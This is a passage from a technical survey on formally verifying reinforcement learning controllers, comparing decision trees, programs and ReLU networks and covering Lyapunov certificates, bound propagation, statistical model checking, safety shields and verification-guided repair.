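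The general recipe also has a gap. Bastani and colleagues compute the region of attraction for the leaf's formula and keep the part that lies inside the leaf. But a state can cross the leaf's boundary even while V is falling, and the tree then switches to a different formula. To rule this out, the whole region V(s) ≤ ρ should fit inside the leaf.

A barrier function provides a similar proof for invariance properties. It is negative at every starting state and positive at every unsafe one, and its conditions ensure that its value never crosses zero as the system runs. The proof can cover an unlimited number of steps without checking each one. Manganaris and colleagues describe methods that train neural networks to act as Lyapunov or barrier functions. Training checks the conditions only at sampled states, so some of these methods then use an SMT solver to check the rest.

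### How much depends on the model

Every closed-loop proof is about a model, and the real system may behave differently. The toy Pong proof does not extend to Atari Pong, for which Bastani and colleagues had no equations, and the cart-pole proofs depend on how accurate their approximations are.

One solution is to include the model's error in the proof. *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2020) does this for models learned from data by adding a bound on the modelling error to the learned model before calculating which states the system can reach. If the policy isn't safe from every starting state, the method also identifies the starting states from which it is safe.

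The effect of a small prediction error depends on the policy. Suppose each prediction can be off by 0.01. If the policy shrinks deviations by 10% per step, the accumulated error never exceeds 0.1, however many steps the proof covers. If deviations grow by 10% per step, the error reaches 0.16 after ten steps and 11.6 after fifty, by which time the predicted range is probably too wide to prove safety. The error bound must also be correct, and a bound estimated from recorded data could be too small if some conditions are missing from the data.

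A more cautious method, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, assumes that disturbances always push the system in the worst direction, and calculates the states from which the controller can still keep the system safe. The traditional version does this on a grid, whose size grows exponentially with the number of readings. With 100 values per reading, four readings need 100 million grid points and eight need 10¹⁶. Newer versions replace the grid with a neural network, which scales better but introduces its own approximation errors.

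According to Manganaris and colleagues, methods that follow sets of states, as in the cart example, depend on accurate, deterministic models. Most demonstrations use small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars. For robots in less predictable surroundings, Manganaris and colleagues expect researchers to accept probabilistic guarantees, because certainty about future events is almost never possible there.

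## Are programs easier to verify than neural networks?

Most of the proofs described so far were about small decision trees, and many took only seconds. These results don't show that networks would have been harder to check. The best-known evidence that networks are harder to check comes from a single experiment.

### The 2018 comparison

In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani and colleagues measured how long it took to calculate local robustness at five random states of Atari Pong. Their 769-node decision tree took just under 2.9 seconds per state. They also trained a neural network on the same seven inputs and analysed it with Reluplex, a 2017 solver for neural networks. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the states and had not finished the fifth after an hour. On the four states that Reluplex finished, the calculation was between 4 and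 220 times faster for the tree.

The tree's results were also more precise. Reluplex only determines whether a change of a given size can alter the action, so Bastani and colleagues had to run it four times per state to narrow the robustness down to within 0.1. The tree calculation was accurate to within 0.00001.

Bastani and colleagues concluded that verifying trees is orders of magnitude more scalable than verifying neural networks, but they tested only five states of one game, which is little evidence for such a general claim. They checked only local robustness, a weak substitute for safety. The two policies were also unrelated, since the tree imitated a teacher that plays from the screen image and the network was trained separately. They don't report the network's size or score, and a smaller network might have been much quicker to check. Much better tools have since replaced the 2017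 version of Reluplex.

### Why the form matters

A tree's robustness at a state is the distance to the nearest leaf with a different action, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of leaves. The 769-node tree has 385 leaves and took about 8 milliseconds per leaf. DAgger's 7,967-node tree for the same game has 3,984 leaves and took 36 to 40 seconds per state, or 9 to 10 milliseconds per leaf. Bastani and colleagues solved a linear program for each leaf, but these times could be much shorter. A leaf of an ordinary tree covers a box of states, and computing the distance to a box takes only a few comparisons per reading.

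Most verifiable networks are built from ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive (the unit is on) and 0 otherwise (the unit is off). For any given on-off pattern, the whole network is a linear function and easy to check. The difficulty is the number of patterns. Fifty units have 2⁵⁰ patterns, or about 10¹⁵, although many of them can't occur. The number that can occur depends on the number of inputs as well as the number of units. In a network with one layer, each unit divides the input space along a flat boundary, so fifty units divide it into at most 1,276 pieces if there are two inputs and at most 118 million if there are seven.

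Adding layers can multiply the number of pieces even when the network has a single input. As x goes from 0 to 1, the function 2·relu(x) − 4·relu(x − 0.5) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding its output into a second copy produces two peaks, and a third copy produces four. Ten copies use 20 units and produce 1,024 straight pieces.

Checking exactly whether a ReLU network can violate a property is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is quick to check, but every known method for finding one, or ruling one out, takes exponential time in the worst case. Listing all the unsafe states is harder still, and *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* classes it as #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula. In a single decision tree, the unsafe states are those that lead to a leaf with a forbidden action, and one pass through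 the tree finds all such leaves.

### Programs that are as hard to check as networks

These advantages of single decision trees don't extend to programs in general. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019) argues that one tree may not be enough for demanding problems, so it verifies ensembles, which combine the outputs of many trees. Verifying an ensemble is NP-hard. To see why, take a formula with 100 clauses such as "a or b or not c". A small tree can test each clause and output 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise. The outputs can add up to 100 only if some choice of values makes every clause true, and deciding whether such a choice exists is NP-complete.

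The same argument applies to short, readable code. Replacing each tree with a line such as "if a or b or not c: count = count + 1" gives a program of about 100 lines with no loops. A decision tree with 20 tests has 21 leaves, but 20 separate "if" statements in a row can have 2²⁰ paths, or about a million. A program's length is therefore a poor measure of how many cases it has. In general-purpose code, some properties are undecidable.

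Loops add another difficulty. Suppose part of a driving policy sets a speed limit as follows:

```
limit = 1
for each car nearby:
    limit = min(limit, distance / 50)
```

The property to prove is that the limit never exceeds 1. A solver can prove this for three cars if the loop body is written out three times, but that proof doesn't cover four cars. A proof for any number of cars needs a loop invariant, the counterpart of the inductive invariant in the Pong proof. Here "limit ≤ 1" works, because it is true at the start and taking a minimum can't raise the limit. For a more complicated loop, finding an invariant may be the hardest part of the proof.

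Memory is easier to verify in a program than in a neural network, at least when the program is a state machine. A machine with four modes has at most four times as many cases per step as one without memory. A recurrent network stores its memory as a list of continuous numbers. According to *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, existing methods either follow such a network for a fixed number of steps or approximate its memory. The approximations can include memory values that no real sequence of observations would produce, which leads to false alarms.

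### How neural network verifiers work now

Current tools try to avoid checking every on-off pattern of the network's units. They calculate bounds on each unit's output, pass these bounds through the network, and split the problem into cases only where the bounds are too loose.

A ReLU whose input z lies between −1 and 1 has an output between 0 and 1. The simplest method, interval bound propagation, passes only this range to the next layer, so it loses the connection between the output and z. Linear bound propagation preserves the connection by bounding the output between two straight lines. The upper line is 0.5·z + 0.5, which equals 0 at z = −1 and 1 at z = 1. The lower line is α·z, where the verifier can choose any slope α between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5 and an input of 0.5, the lines bound the output between 0.25 and 0.75, while the true output is 0.5.

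Now suppose a policy calculates the acceleration

y = relu(x) − 2·relu(x − 0.5)

from a reading x between −1 and 1, and y must stay below 0.6. The highest value it actually reaches is 0.5.

- With intervals, the first unit is at most 1 and the second is at least 0, so y ≤ 1. This is too loose to prove the property.
- With straight lines, the first unit is at most 0.5·x + 0.5. With α = 0.25, the second is at least 0.25·(x − 0.5). Subtracting twice the second from the first cancels x and gives y ≤ 0.75, which is better but still not enough.
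- The verifier then splits the problem at x = 0. For negative x, both units are off and y is 0. For positive x, the first unit's output is exactly x, and α = 0.5 for the second gives y ≤ x − (x − 0.5) = 0.5. Both halves stay below 0.6, so the property holds.

This last step is called branch and bound. It still takes exponential time in the worst case, because each split can double the work. But a unit that stays on, or stays off, for every input being checked needs no split. A small perturbation of one state usually switches few units, so some properties of a very large network can be easier to prove than a property of a small network over a wide range of inputs.

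The leading tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, which tunes the slopes by gradient methods and includes the constraints from each split in its bounds. Most of this runs on a graphics processor. It came first out of seven tools in the contest described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). Tools earned 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and lost 150 for a wrong answer, which discouraged guessing. The 25 benchmarks included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights, though the tools didn't necessarily solve every problem in each benchmark. *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next round for July 2026, so the ranking may have changed.

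Networks that choose actions are often much smaller than image classifiers. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* compares tools on CartPole, LunarLander, a task in which an aircraft rejoins a formation, and ACAS Xu, a set of collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. The tools again checked a local property, that sensor noise does not change the action in an unsafe way. As the number of checks grew, bound propagation consistently beat exact solvers, which include Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. Bastani and colleagues' timings for networks therefore come from a type of tool that is no longer the best choice for this job.

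Listing all the unsafe inputs is still slow. On VCAS, another collision-avoidance task, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, or about an hour and three quarters. Approximate methods are much faster but find only part of the unsafe region. The table shows how much of the region each method found and how long it took. PREMAP marks only inputs that are certainly unsafe, while RF-ProVe relies on sampling and has an error of up to 0.3%.

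| Task | PREMAP | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|
| VCAS | 90.8% in 12.8 s | 90.5% in 0.3 s |
| CartPole | 75.5% in 32.4 s | 76.8% in 4.5 s |
| LunarLander | 75.1% in 85.4 s | 75.6% in 59 s |
| Rejoining a formation | 78.7% in 656.5 s | 90.1% in 66 s |

Manganaris and colleagues note that many verification tools handle only fairly shallow networks of ReLUs or similar units, while the best robot policies increasingly use transformers and diffusion models. α,β-CROWN accepts transformers, but tight bounds are harder to obtain for them because their attention layers aren't piecewise linear.

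### Many steps

A proof about the closed loop has to follow the policy and the environment over time, so the number of cases can multiply at every step, whatever the kind of policy. The toy Pong tree had 16 leaves, so over 40 steps it could in principle pass through 16⁴⁰ (about 10⁴⁸) sequences of leaves. Z3 could rule out huge groups of these at once, but far more of them might be possible in a less orderly environment.

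The environment can make a proof fail even if the policy does nothing. Suppose the state is two numbers, and each step rotates it by 45 degrees about the origin. If the starting states form a square, the reachable states form a square of the same size after every step. But a method that stores them as an upright box has to draw a larger box around the tilted square, with sides 1.41 times as long, and repeat this at each step. After ten steps the box has 1,024 times the original area and probably overlaps some unsafe states. This is called the wrapping effect. Manganaris and colleagues report that it spoiled many early proofs about neural controllers, because the error from boxing the network's outputs compounded with the error from boxing the motion. Later tools, such as Sherlock, replace the network with a polynomial that closely matches it over the current range of states, which keeps more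 information about how the action depends on the state.

König and colleagues faced a similar choice with decision trees. A tree's thresholds divide boxes exactly. Zonotopes, symmetrical shapes that can be tilted and stretched, follow linear motion exactly and avoid the wrapping effect, but cutting one at a threshold generally leaves a shape that isn't a zonotope, so the method has to enlarge it. König and colleagues used boxes for CartPole and zonotopes for MountainCarContinuous, and say that the better choice depends on the environment. Exact cuts, the tree's main advantage, therefore help less in some environments than in others.

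On MountainCarContinuous, researchers divided the range of starting positions into 16,384 slices and checked each separately. After further training, they proved in 53 of 60 runs that the car reaches the goal within 200 steps from every permitted start. Two earlier proofs for this car, one for a decision tree and one for a neural controller, covered only 15–30% of the starts, so the tree form alone can't explain the newer result.

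For networks, one way to cover many steps is to prove something about a single step. The standard example is a Lyapunov function V, the energy-like quantity that must fall until the system is at rest. Researchers train one network as the controller and often another as V. The verifier then combines both networks with the equations of motion into one function, and proves that

V(next state) − V(current state) < 0

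for every state in a region, usually leaving out a tiny area around the balance point. If the system also can't leave the region, V keeps falling for as long as it runs. The proof covers any number of steps, but bound propagation only has to analyse one.

In 2018, the only way Bastani and colleagues knew to prove a neural policy stable was to check the state space piece by piece. When they tried this on cart-pole, it ran for more than ten minutes and covered 10⁻¹⁵ of the volume that their own method proved stable in 3.9 seconds. Neural Lyapunov functions are now a regular test case for verifiers. Kaulen and colleagues report that a new technique in α,β-CROWN, which discards parts of the input region that can't contain a counterexample, cut the running time on these functions by more than half.

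Training may fail to find a valid certificate, and proofs remain slow when the environment is random. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) trains a certificate to prove that a policy reaches its goal and avoids danger with at least a given probability. For one system with three state variables, proving a probability of at least 0.999999 took about 450 seconds. For a planar robot, also with three state variables, successful proofs for 0.9999 took about 400 seconds, and none succeeded for 0.999999.

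A different approach, predicate abstraction, groups states by statements that are true of them, such as "the truck is empty", and checks transitions between the groups. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) criticises it because it needs a formal model of the environment and a person to supply the statements. Verifying a program would also require the environment model.

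### Guarantees without opening the policy

Some verification methods work on both programs and neural networks because they only use the policy's outputs. One is probabilistic model checking, which Gross used for policies whose weights a language model had written. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) starts from the initial state and gets the probability of each action from the network. It adds every state that these actions can lead to, and repeats this until it finds no new states. The model checker only has to analyse these reachable states.

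A deeper network takes longer to answer each query but doesn't require more queries. Garrido-Merchán's key-and-door task has 16,944 reachable states, so checking them all would take 16,944 queries, whether the policy was a network or a list of rules. Checking every state is limited by the number of states, which can grow exponentially with the number of readings.

Statistical model checking also works with continuous states, and it needs only a simulator. It runs the policy in randomly drawn scenarios and calculates how confident one can be that failures are rare. If a policy failed in more than 1% of scenarios, its chance of passing 459 in a row would be less than 0.99⁴⁵⁹, which is just under 1%. After 459 straight successes, one can therefore claim with 99% confidence that the policy fails at most 1% of the time.

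*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) uses a test of this kind to train neural policies for simulated robots. When a policy fails, the method adds the failed scenarios to the training set and continues the search. To pass, a policy must succeed in well over 1,000 random scenarios in a row. Requiring more than 459 makes sense because the search submits several candidates, and each one is another chance for a bad policy to pass by luck.

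On Humanoid, a simulated human figure that has to run without falling, Curcio and colleagues certified a minimum return of 12,240, while the best conventional method in their comparison had an average return of 11,888. The result is impressive because programs have rarely been tried on robots this complex, and exact proofs about such robots are far beyond current methods. But the certificate allows one failure in a hundred episodes, so it doesn't establish their claim that the humanoid never falls, regardless of its initial state. By the same calculation, lowering the limit to one in a million would take about 4.6 million successes in a row. The guarantee also applies only to the starting positions and disturbances that the simulator draws at random, and a real robot may encounter others.

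The same test is useful for checking existing policies. Curcio and colleagues applied it to 25 ready-made neural policies for four robots, looking only at safety, and 19 failed, including all four Humanoid policies.

Most of the computation goes into training. Finding the Humanoid policy took about 17 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, or roughly 10,900 hours on a single core, while conventional methods took between 5 and 20 hours with one graphics card. Testing a finished policy takes only about a thousand episodes, and a program's only advantage over a network in that test is that it may run slightly faster.

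### Does the form of the policy decide?

Bastani and colleagues argue that a policy's form determines how easy it is to verify, because a tree's cases are explicit and a network's aren't. Theory supports them for a single tree and a single decision. Modern verifiers have reduced the practical difference for small networks, but verification time is still less predictable for networks than for trees. A 600-leaf tree takes about twice as long to verify as a 300-leaf tree, while two networks of the same size may take very different times.

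The alternative view is that size, the number of readings and the environment matter more than the type of policy. A tree that copies a complicated network may need an enormous number of leaves, so a distilled policy can be hard to verify because of its size rather than its type. Results on CartPole also support this view. Proofs for its trees grew from ten steps to more than 90 on average, largely because methods for tracking reachable states improved. Even so, some of König and colleagues' runs ran out of memory.

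This second view is more convincing for proofs over many steps, because replacing the network with a tree would leave the largest obstacles in place. A small program can still help, since a person can sometimes see from it which invariant to try, as with the loop that sets a speed limit. Nobody seems to have measured how much this helps.

Direct comparisons since 2018 are scarce. In 2019, *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* reported that there was no established benchmark for comparing different types of model on both accuracy and verification. In 2026, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* found no standard benchmarks for proofs over many steps, even for comparing neural networks with each other.

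Kohler and colleagues came close to a direct comparison, because they had distilled both trees and small networks from the same teachers. For each environment, they generated 500 random queries to check whether any state in a given range could lead to an action in a given range. They counted only the queries where the answer was no, because only those amount to a safety proof. The time to verify a network grew exponentially with its size. They left out the trees because trees need different software, which would make the times hard to compare.

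That is a fair scientific caution, but someone choosing a policy mainly wants to know how long a proof takes with the best tool for each type. A more useful experiment would take a tree and a network with the same return on the same task, verify each with the best current tool under the same time limit, and count how many properties each tool proves or disproves. It should also include the time spent producing the tree, since a quick proof saves less time overall if distilling and repairing the tree took days.

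## Can proofs be made part of the training?

In most of the work described so far, the proof comes after training. If it fails, someone has to find out why, change the policy and try again, as Bastani and colleagues did when they added a node to their Pong tree by hand. Counterexample-guided synthesis automates this cycle:

1. Propose a program.
2. Try to prove that it meets the specification.
3. If the proof succeeds, stop. If it fails, find a case that breaks the specification or that the proof doesn't cover.
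4. Require the next program to handle that case, and go back to step 1. Give up if time runs out.

Suppose a cart can stay still or move 0.3 closer to a wall, and the program is "if the distance is at most c, stay; otherwise move". With c = 0.1, the verifier finds that a cart at distance 0.2 ends up at −0.1, inside the wall, so c must be at least 0.2. With c = 0.2 it finds a crash from 0.25, and with c = 0.25 a crash from 0.28. If each proposal raises c only enough to prevent the last crash, the loop can run forever, with c approaching 0.3. Proposing c = 0.9 would end the loop, but the cart would hardly ever move. The loop therefore needs a measure of performance too, commonly how closely the program resembles a trained network.

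### A verified program behind the network

Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, start with a trained network and search for a simple program that resembles it and has a safety proof. One of their tasks is to keep a pendulum upright, and the sketch is a weighted sum of its angle and angular velocity. The search shifts the weights slightly in a random direction and in the opposite one, runs both versions, and moves towards the one that acts more like the network, with a large penalty for unsafe states. It found

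action = −12.05·angle − 5.87·angular velocity.

A solver then searches for a polynomial barrier function that separates the starting states from the unsafe ones. The states where this polynomial is at most 0 form an inductive invariant, which the system can't leave while the program is in control.

If the solver finds no barrier, the program may still be safe, because the polynomial may be too simple to prove it. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat any starting state not yet covered by a proof as a counterexample. The algorithm keeps halving the region around that state until it finds a program and a barrier for the smaller region. It then adds them as a new branch and picks another uncovered starting state.

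On an oscillator with position x and velocity y, the first program was 0.39x − 1.41y. Its barrier polynomial is about 1,130 at the start x = 2.249, y = 2, so the proof didn't cover that start. The algorithm added the program 0.88x − 2.34y, whose barrier is about −164 there. Together the two invariants cover every start:

```
if barrier_1(x, y) <= 0:    action = 0.39*x - 1.41*y
elif barrier_2(x, y) <= 0:  action = 0.88*x - 2.34*y
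```

The regions could in principle keep shrinking forever, but the algorithm finished on all 15 systems that Zhu and colleagues tried.

These proofs apply to the program, not to the network it resembles. Zhu and colleagues keep the network and use the program as a shield. At each step, the shield predicts the state the network's action would lead to. If that state is inside the invariant, the network's action goes ahead. Otherwise the program acts and keeps the system inside the invariant. The network can be any size, because the proof concerns only the program, its invariant and the model of the environment.

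The program also has fewer requirements to meet as a shield, because it only has to be safe, whereas a program that acts alone must also be good at the task. On all 15 systems, the shielded network reached a steady state in fewer steps than the program did alone.

Zhu and colleagues simulated each system 1,000 times for 5,000 steps, or 5 million decisions per system. The table shows six of the eight systems on which the unshielded network sometimes failed. The shields prevented all of these failures.

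| System | State variables | Failures without shield | Interventions | Extra running time | Steps to settle, shielded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 2 | 182 | 185 | 6.41% | 7.2 | 9.8 |
| Pendulum | 2 | 60 | 65 | 9.65% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| CartPole | 4 | 47 | 1,799 | 5.62% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving car | 4 | 61 | 236 | 4.66% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
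| Platoon of eight cars | 16 | 40 | 1,080 | 6.05% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator with filter | 18 | 371 | 93,703 | 21.31% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

Even on the filtered oscillator, the shield overrode less than 2% of the network's decisions, and about a quarter of those overrides were unnecessary. In the platoon, every override was needed, because the network often chose another unsafe action right after a correction.

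The intervention counts depend heavily on the set-up. In a separate test, a pendulum shield whose polynomial had the same degree, 4, intervened 40,542 times instead of 65. Zhu and colleagues don't explain the difference. Raising the degree to 8 reduced the count to 30,787, because a more flexible polynomial can enclose more of the safe states. A higher-degree polynomial also takes longer to evaluate, and for the self-driving car the extra running time rose from 7% to 27%.

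### Where the protection ends

A shield can only protect a system that starts inside its invariant. Outside the invariant, the program has no proven action to fall back on, and the programs in Zhu and colleagues' paper abort.

The shield also relies on the model both in the proof and in every prediction. Suppose the cart is 0.35 from the wall and the network chooses an action that would move it 0.30 closer. The model predicts a remaining distance of 0.05, so the shield allows the action. If the real cart moves 0.06 farther than predicted, it hits the wall. A safety margin of 0.1 for model error would block this action. A margin of 0.3 would block every action predicted to end within 0.3 of the wall, including many safe ones. A larger margin protects against a worse model but blocks more useful actions.

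Zhu and colleagues can include such disturbances in the proof. They propose estimating the bounds by fitting a normal distribution to data, but a normal distribution has no largest value, so a real disturbance may occasionally exceed the bounds. Their proofs also treat time as separate steps, 0.01 seconds apart in the experiments, and use an approximation that they say can be poor for strongly nonlinear systems.

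If the environment changes in a known way, making a new shield is quicker than training a new network. When Zhu and colleagues lengthened CartPole's pole by 0.15 metres, the existing network failed 3 times in 1,000 runs. A new shield took 239 seconds to make and prevented these failures with 8 interventions, while training a network of that size took at least 1,500 seconds. When they added an obstacle to the self-driving task, the new shield had to intervene 108,320 times. In both cases, someone had to know about the change and add it to the model.

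### A shield that improves during learning

A shield can also protect an agent while it is still learning, when it is most likely to try dangerous actions. But a fixed shield blocks every action that its original invariant can't justify, even if the network has since found a better route that is also safe. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*, address this with REVEL, which proves new shields as training proceeds. Its policy has the form

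```
if every state the network's action could lead to is in the invariant:
    use the network's action
else:
    use the shield's action
```

A worst-case model supplies the set of states that an action could lead to. REVEL adapts PROPEL's lift-and-project scheme, and each round works as follows:

1. Lift: train a network to imitate the current shield, and keep the shield as a backup.
2. Update: improve the network by policy gradient. The shield and its invariant stay the same, so every policy tried in this step is safe.
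3. Project: fit a new shield to the combined policy, and prove it safe.

The shield divides the state space into regions, each with its own linear formula. In the projection step, REVEL splits a region in two and adjusts the formula for each half by gradient descent. It uses abstract interpretation to ensure that every adjusted formula is still safe. This technique runs a program on a set of values at once, using a simple shape, such as a box, that contains every value that could occur. König and colleagues' box calculations for decision trees work similarly.

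REVEL puts a box around the controller's parameters as well as the states. Suppose a cart is between 0 and 0.6 from a wall and moves closer by k times its distance, where k is between 0.1 and 0.3. The new distance is between 0.7 and 0.9 times the old one, so it lies between 0 and 0.54. This is inside the original range, so a single calculation proves that no controller with k between 0.1 and 0.3 ever drives through the wall. If a gradient step gives k = 0.35, REVEL uses 0.30 instead and computes a new box around that value before the next step.

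Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with a fixed shield, DDPG, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO) on ten simulated tasks. CPO is designed to keep the expected amount of unsafe behaviour below a limit. DDPG and CPO each broke the safety rules during training on eight of the ten tasks. On the noisy-road task, DDPG averaged 1,130 violations per training run and CPO averaged 8,526. REVEL's proofs rule out such violations if the model is correct.

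REVEL's final policies were about as good as DDPG's, or better, on seven tasks. They beat the fixed shield on four, and by a wide margin on noisy-road and mountain-car. One task was to follow another car as closely as possible without hitting it. The policy with the fixed shield slowed down earliest, and the DDPG and CPO policies crashed. REVEL's policy closed the gap faster than the fixed shield allowed, braked later and still avoided a crash.

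On eight of the ten tasks, building and proving shields took an average of 87% of the training time. On a two-dimensional version of noisy-road, the shields took about seven hours and the network about 16 minutes. But verifying the networks directly wasn't a realistic alternative, since the best tools of the time failed to verify any of them within half an hour.

REVEL also requires a safe initial shield and a worst-case model, both of which Anderson and colleagues built by hand. The model stays fixed even if the agent's experience contradicts it. A cautious shield can also slow learning. REVEL's regret bound has an extra term, compared with PROPEL's, that grows with how often the shield intervenes, because the network learns nothing useful from a step that the shield decides.

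### Turning a failed proof into a loss

A shielded policy is still mostly a neural network. The learner can instead keep changing a program until a proof succeeds, which gives a program that is safe by itself. *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning with Formal Verification* presents a system called Marvel, which measures how badly the program violates the specification in the worst case and trains it to reduce that violation. *Verification-guided Programmatic Controller Synthesis* (Wang and Zhu, 2023) uses the same approach in a system called VEL.

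VEL starts with a program written in Qiu and Zhu's language of softened branches and already trained on reward. It then uses abstract interpretation to compute a sequence of shapes that together contain every state the system can reach, including states between control steps. If the specification is x ≤ b, the loss is the amount by which the largest x in a shape exceeds b, or 0 if it doesn't. VEL takes the largest loss when several conditions must all hold, and the smallest when any one of them is enough. Because the shapes contain every reachable state, a loss of 0 proves that the system meets the specification.

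For example, suppose x must end up no higher than 0.05 and the last shape extends to 0.08. The loss is then 0.03. The verifier can't compute gradients, so VEL changes the program's parameters slightly in a random direction and in the opposite one, and verifies both versions. If their losses are 0.02 and 0.04, it moves the parameters towards the version with the loss of 0.02. In practice it averages over several random directions.

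This can work even when the violation is a false alarm caused by the verifier's approximations and test runs show nothing to fix. Reducing the loss changes how the shape grows, so VEL favours programs that are both safe and easy to prove safe.

VEL produced a verified program for each of its 14 tasks. Seven of the original programs passed verification immediately. The other seven had performed well in tests but needed more training, which took between 2 and 196 seconds including the proofs.

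Wang and Zhu also trained a network for each task and tried to verify it with two tools, ReachNN* and Verisig. On four tasks, neither tool could prove that the network met the specification. On nine of the other ten, the program took less time to verify than the network did with the faster tool. For adaptive cruise control, for instance, verification took 5.6 seconds for the program and 1,512 seconds for the network. The exception was MountainCar, where it took 233 seconds for the program and 52 seconds for the network.

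These proofs are about the closed loop, so they are better evidence that a policy's form affects how hard it is to verify than the 2018 robustness timings are. VEL had adapted half of its programs to its own verifier, but that can't explain the whole difference, because six of the seven programs that needed no adapting also did better than the networks. However, different verifiers checked the programs and the networks, and Wang and Zhu say they didn't intend to compare the tools. The programs were also very small, most with only one or two branches, and newer network verifiers might do better.

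VEL's proofs have a catch for anyone reading the programs. For an oscillator, VEL started from this one:

```
if 28.33*x1 + 4.23*x2 + 4.16 >= 0: action = 6.79*x1 - 8.56*x2 + 0.35
else:                              action = 11.01*x1 - 13.50*x2 + 8.71
```

When x1 and x2 are both 0, the printed program outputs 0.35. But VEL verifies the softened version, which gives the first formula a weight of 98.5% and the second 1.5%, and outputs 0.48. A proof for the softened version doesn't cover the printed program, which has ordinary branches, so the user must either run the softened version or verify the printed one separately.

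Each proof covers a fixed number of steps, but on three tasks Wang and Zhu extended the proof to any number of steps by showing, as in the toy Pong example, that the system always returns to its starting region. In *Deductive Synthesis of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Infinite Horizon Tasks*, they build on this idea by splitting an endless task into shorter ones, training a policy for each, and proving that the combination meets the full specification.

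### Following a tree's advice

A program extracted from a network can also help build a different controller that is correct by design. In *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic* (2020), Alamdari, Avni and colleagues train a network to drive a taxi around a grid and collect as many passengers as possible. They extract decision trees from the network, then require the taxi to visit a petrol station every t steps, a rule that was not part of the network's training.

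Their method treats the problem as a game. One player chooses where new passengers appear, and the other moves the taxi and earns a point whenever it follows the trees' advice. The method looks for a strategy for the second player that earns as many points as possible while always obeying the rule. If the taxi is six moves from the station with seven steps left, the player has to reject advice to move away, because the taxi would then be seven moves away with six steps left. With eight steps left, the player could still follow that advice.

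Unlike a shielded policy, the finished controller doesn't need to run the network. But the method works on a finite set of states, such as the positions on a grid.

Alamdari and colleagues also use trees to predict other agents. If a taxi can move in any way, no controller can guarantee that a bus will reach its destination, because the taxi could block the road. Assuming that the taxi follows a tree extracted from its network makes a guarantee possible. But the tree only approximates the network, so the real taxi may act differently, and the guarantee would then no longer hold.

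### Repairing a controller that fails verification

Preventing only the last action before a crash is often too late. Suppose a car moves a distance equal to its speed at each step, and braking reduces its speed by 1 before it moves. If the car starts braking at speed 3 and a distance of 2.5 from an obstacle, it still moves 2 and then 1, so it crashes. If it had started braking one step earlier, at a distance of 5.5, it would have stopped with 2.5 to spare.

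*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) presents ReachECO, which looks for these earlier repairs. It works on controllers that can be trained by gradient descent but are exactly equivalent to Boolean circuits. Such a controller divides the state space into cells and always takes the same action within a cell. ReachECO follows the reachable states forward until some of them lead to an unsafe state, then tries other actions in the cells responsible. If none helps, it goes back one step and tries again. A constraint solver combines the repairs, since two of them may require different actions in the same cell. ReachECO then repeats the proof, because each repair can lead the system into new states.

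On adaptive cruise control, ReachECO repaired all five controllers in an average of 19 seconds, given only a definition of which states count as a crash. The proofs cover an unlimited number of steps, and the mean reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. When Kresse and colleagues retrained networks with a reward based on the safety rule, none passed every safety test.

A simulated car that had to steer between obstacles was safe in 1,000 test runs but failed verification. ReachECO took 42 seconds to change the car's action in 39 cells. Some of these cells may contain rare failures that testing missed, while others may reflect only the verifier's approximations.

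In a spacecraft docking task, one controller was safe in 75.9% of test runs before repair. ReachECO changed 3,309 of its more than 330 million cells, less than a thousandth of one percent, and proved it safe in just over an hour. The controller is easier to verify than an ordinary network, but no more readable. Another docking controller passed verification without any changes, yet it failed in 4.4% of test runs from a wider range of starting points. Its proof was valid but didn't cover all of those starting points.

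A repaired controller needs no shield when it runs, because the corrections are part of its circuit. Shields can also require less computation than Zhu and colleagues' version. According to Kresse and colleagues, Corsi and colleagues used verification in 2024 to find the regions where a shield needs to be active. Kresse and colleagues consider scaling to larger systems the main remaining challenge for ReachECO, since their own tasks have few state variables.

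Zhu, Anderson, Kresse and their colleagues all report results from simulation, not physical machines, as do Wang and Zhu with VEL. Kresse and colleagues designed their repairs for programmable chips, but they measured the size of the circuits, not how a real vehicle behaves with them. The equations of motion are known in a simulator, so these experiments can't show how often a real machine would behave in ways the model doesn't allow.

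## Can people read and audit a programmatic policy?

A proof covers only the requirements that someone has written down. Siboni and colleagues proved three properties of their steel-rolling program, but it still got stuck because nobody had required it to make progress. A person reading the program might notice such a problem without having specified it in advance, but it is hard to test whether people can do this.

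When Verma and colleagues introduced their racing programs in 2018, they called interpretability "a qualitative metric" that experiments can't easily demonstrate, and they didn't test it with readers. They argued that their policies are compact and readable by construction, and gave the TORCS acceleration program as an example. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, point out that writing a policy as a program doesn't guarantee that it is interpretable, because in a language whose operations add layers and units to a neural network, the programs are neural networks.

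### What an auditor may want

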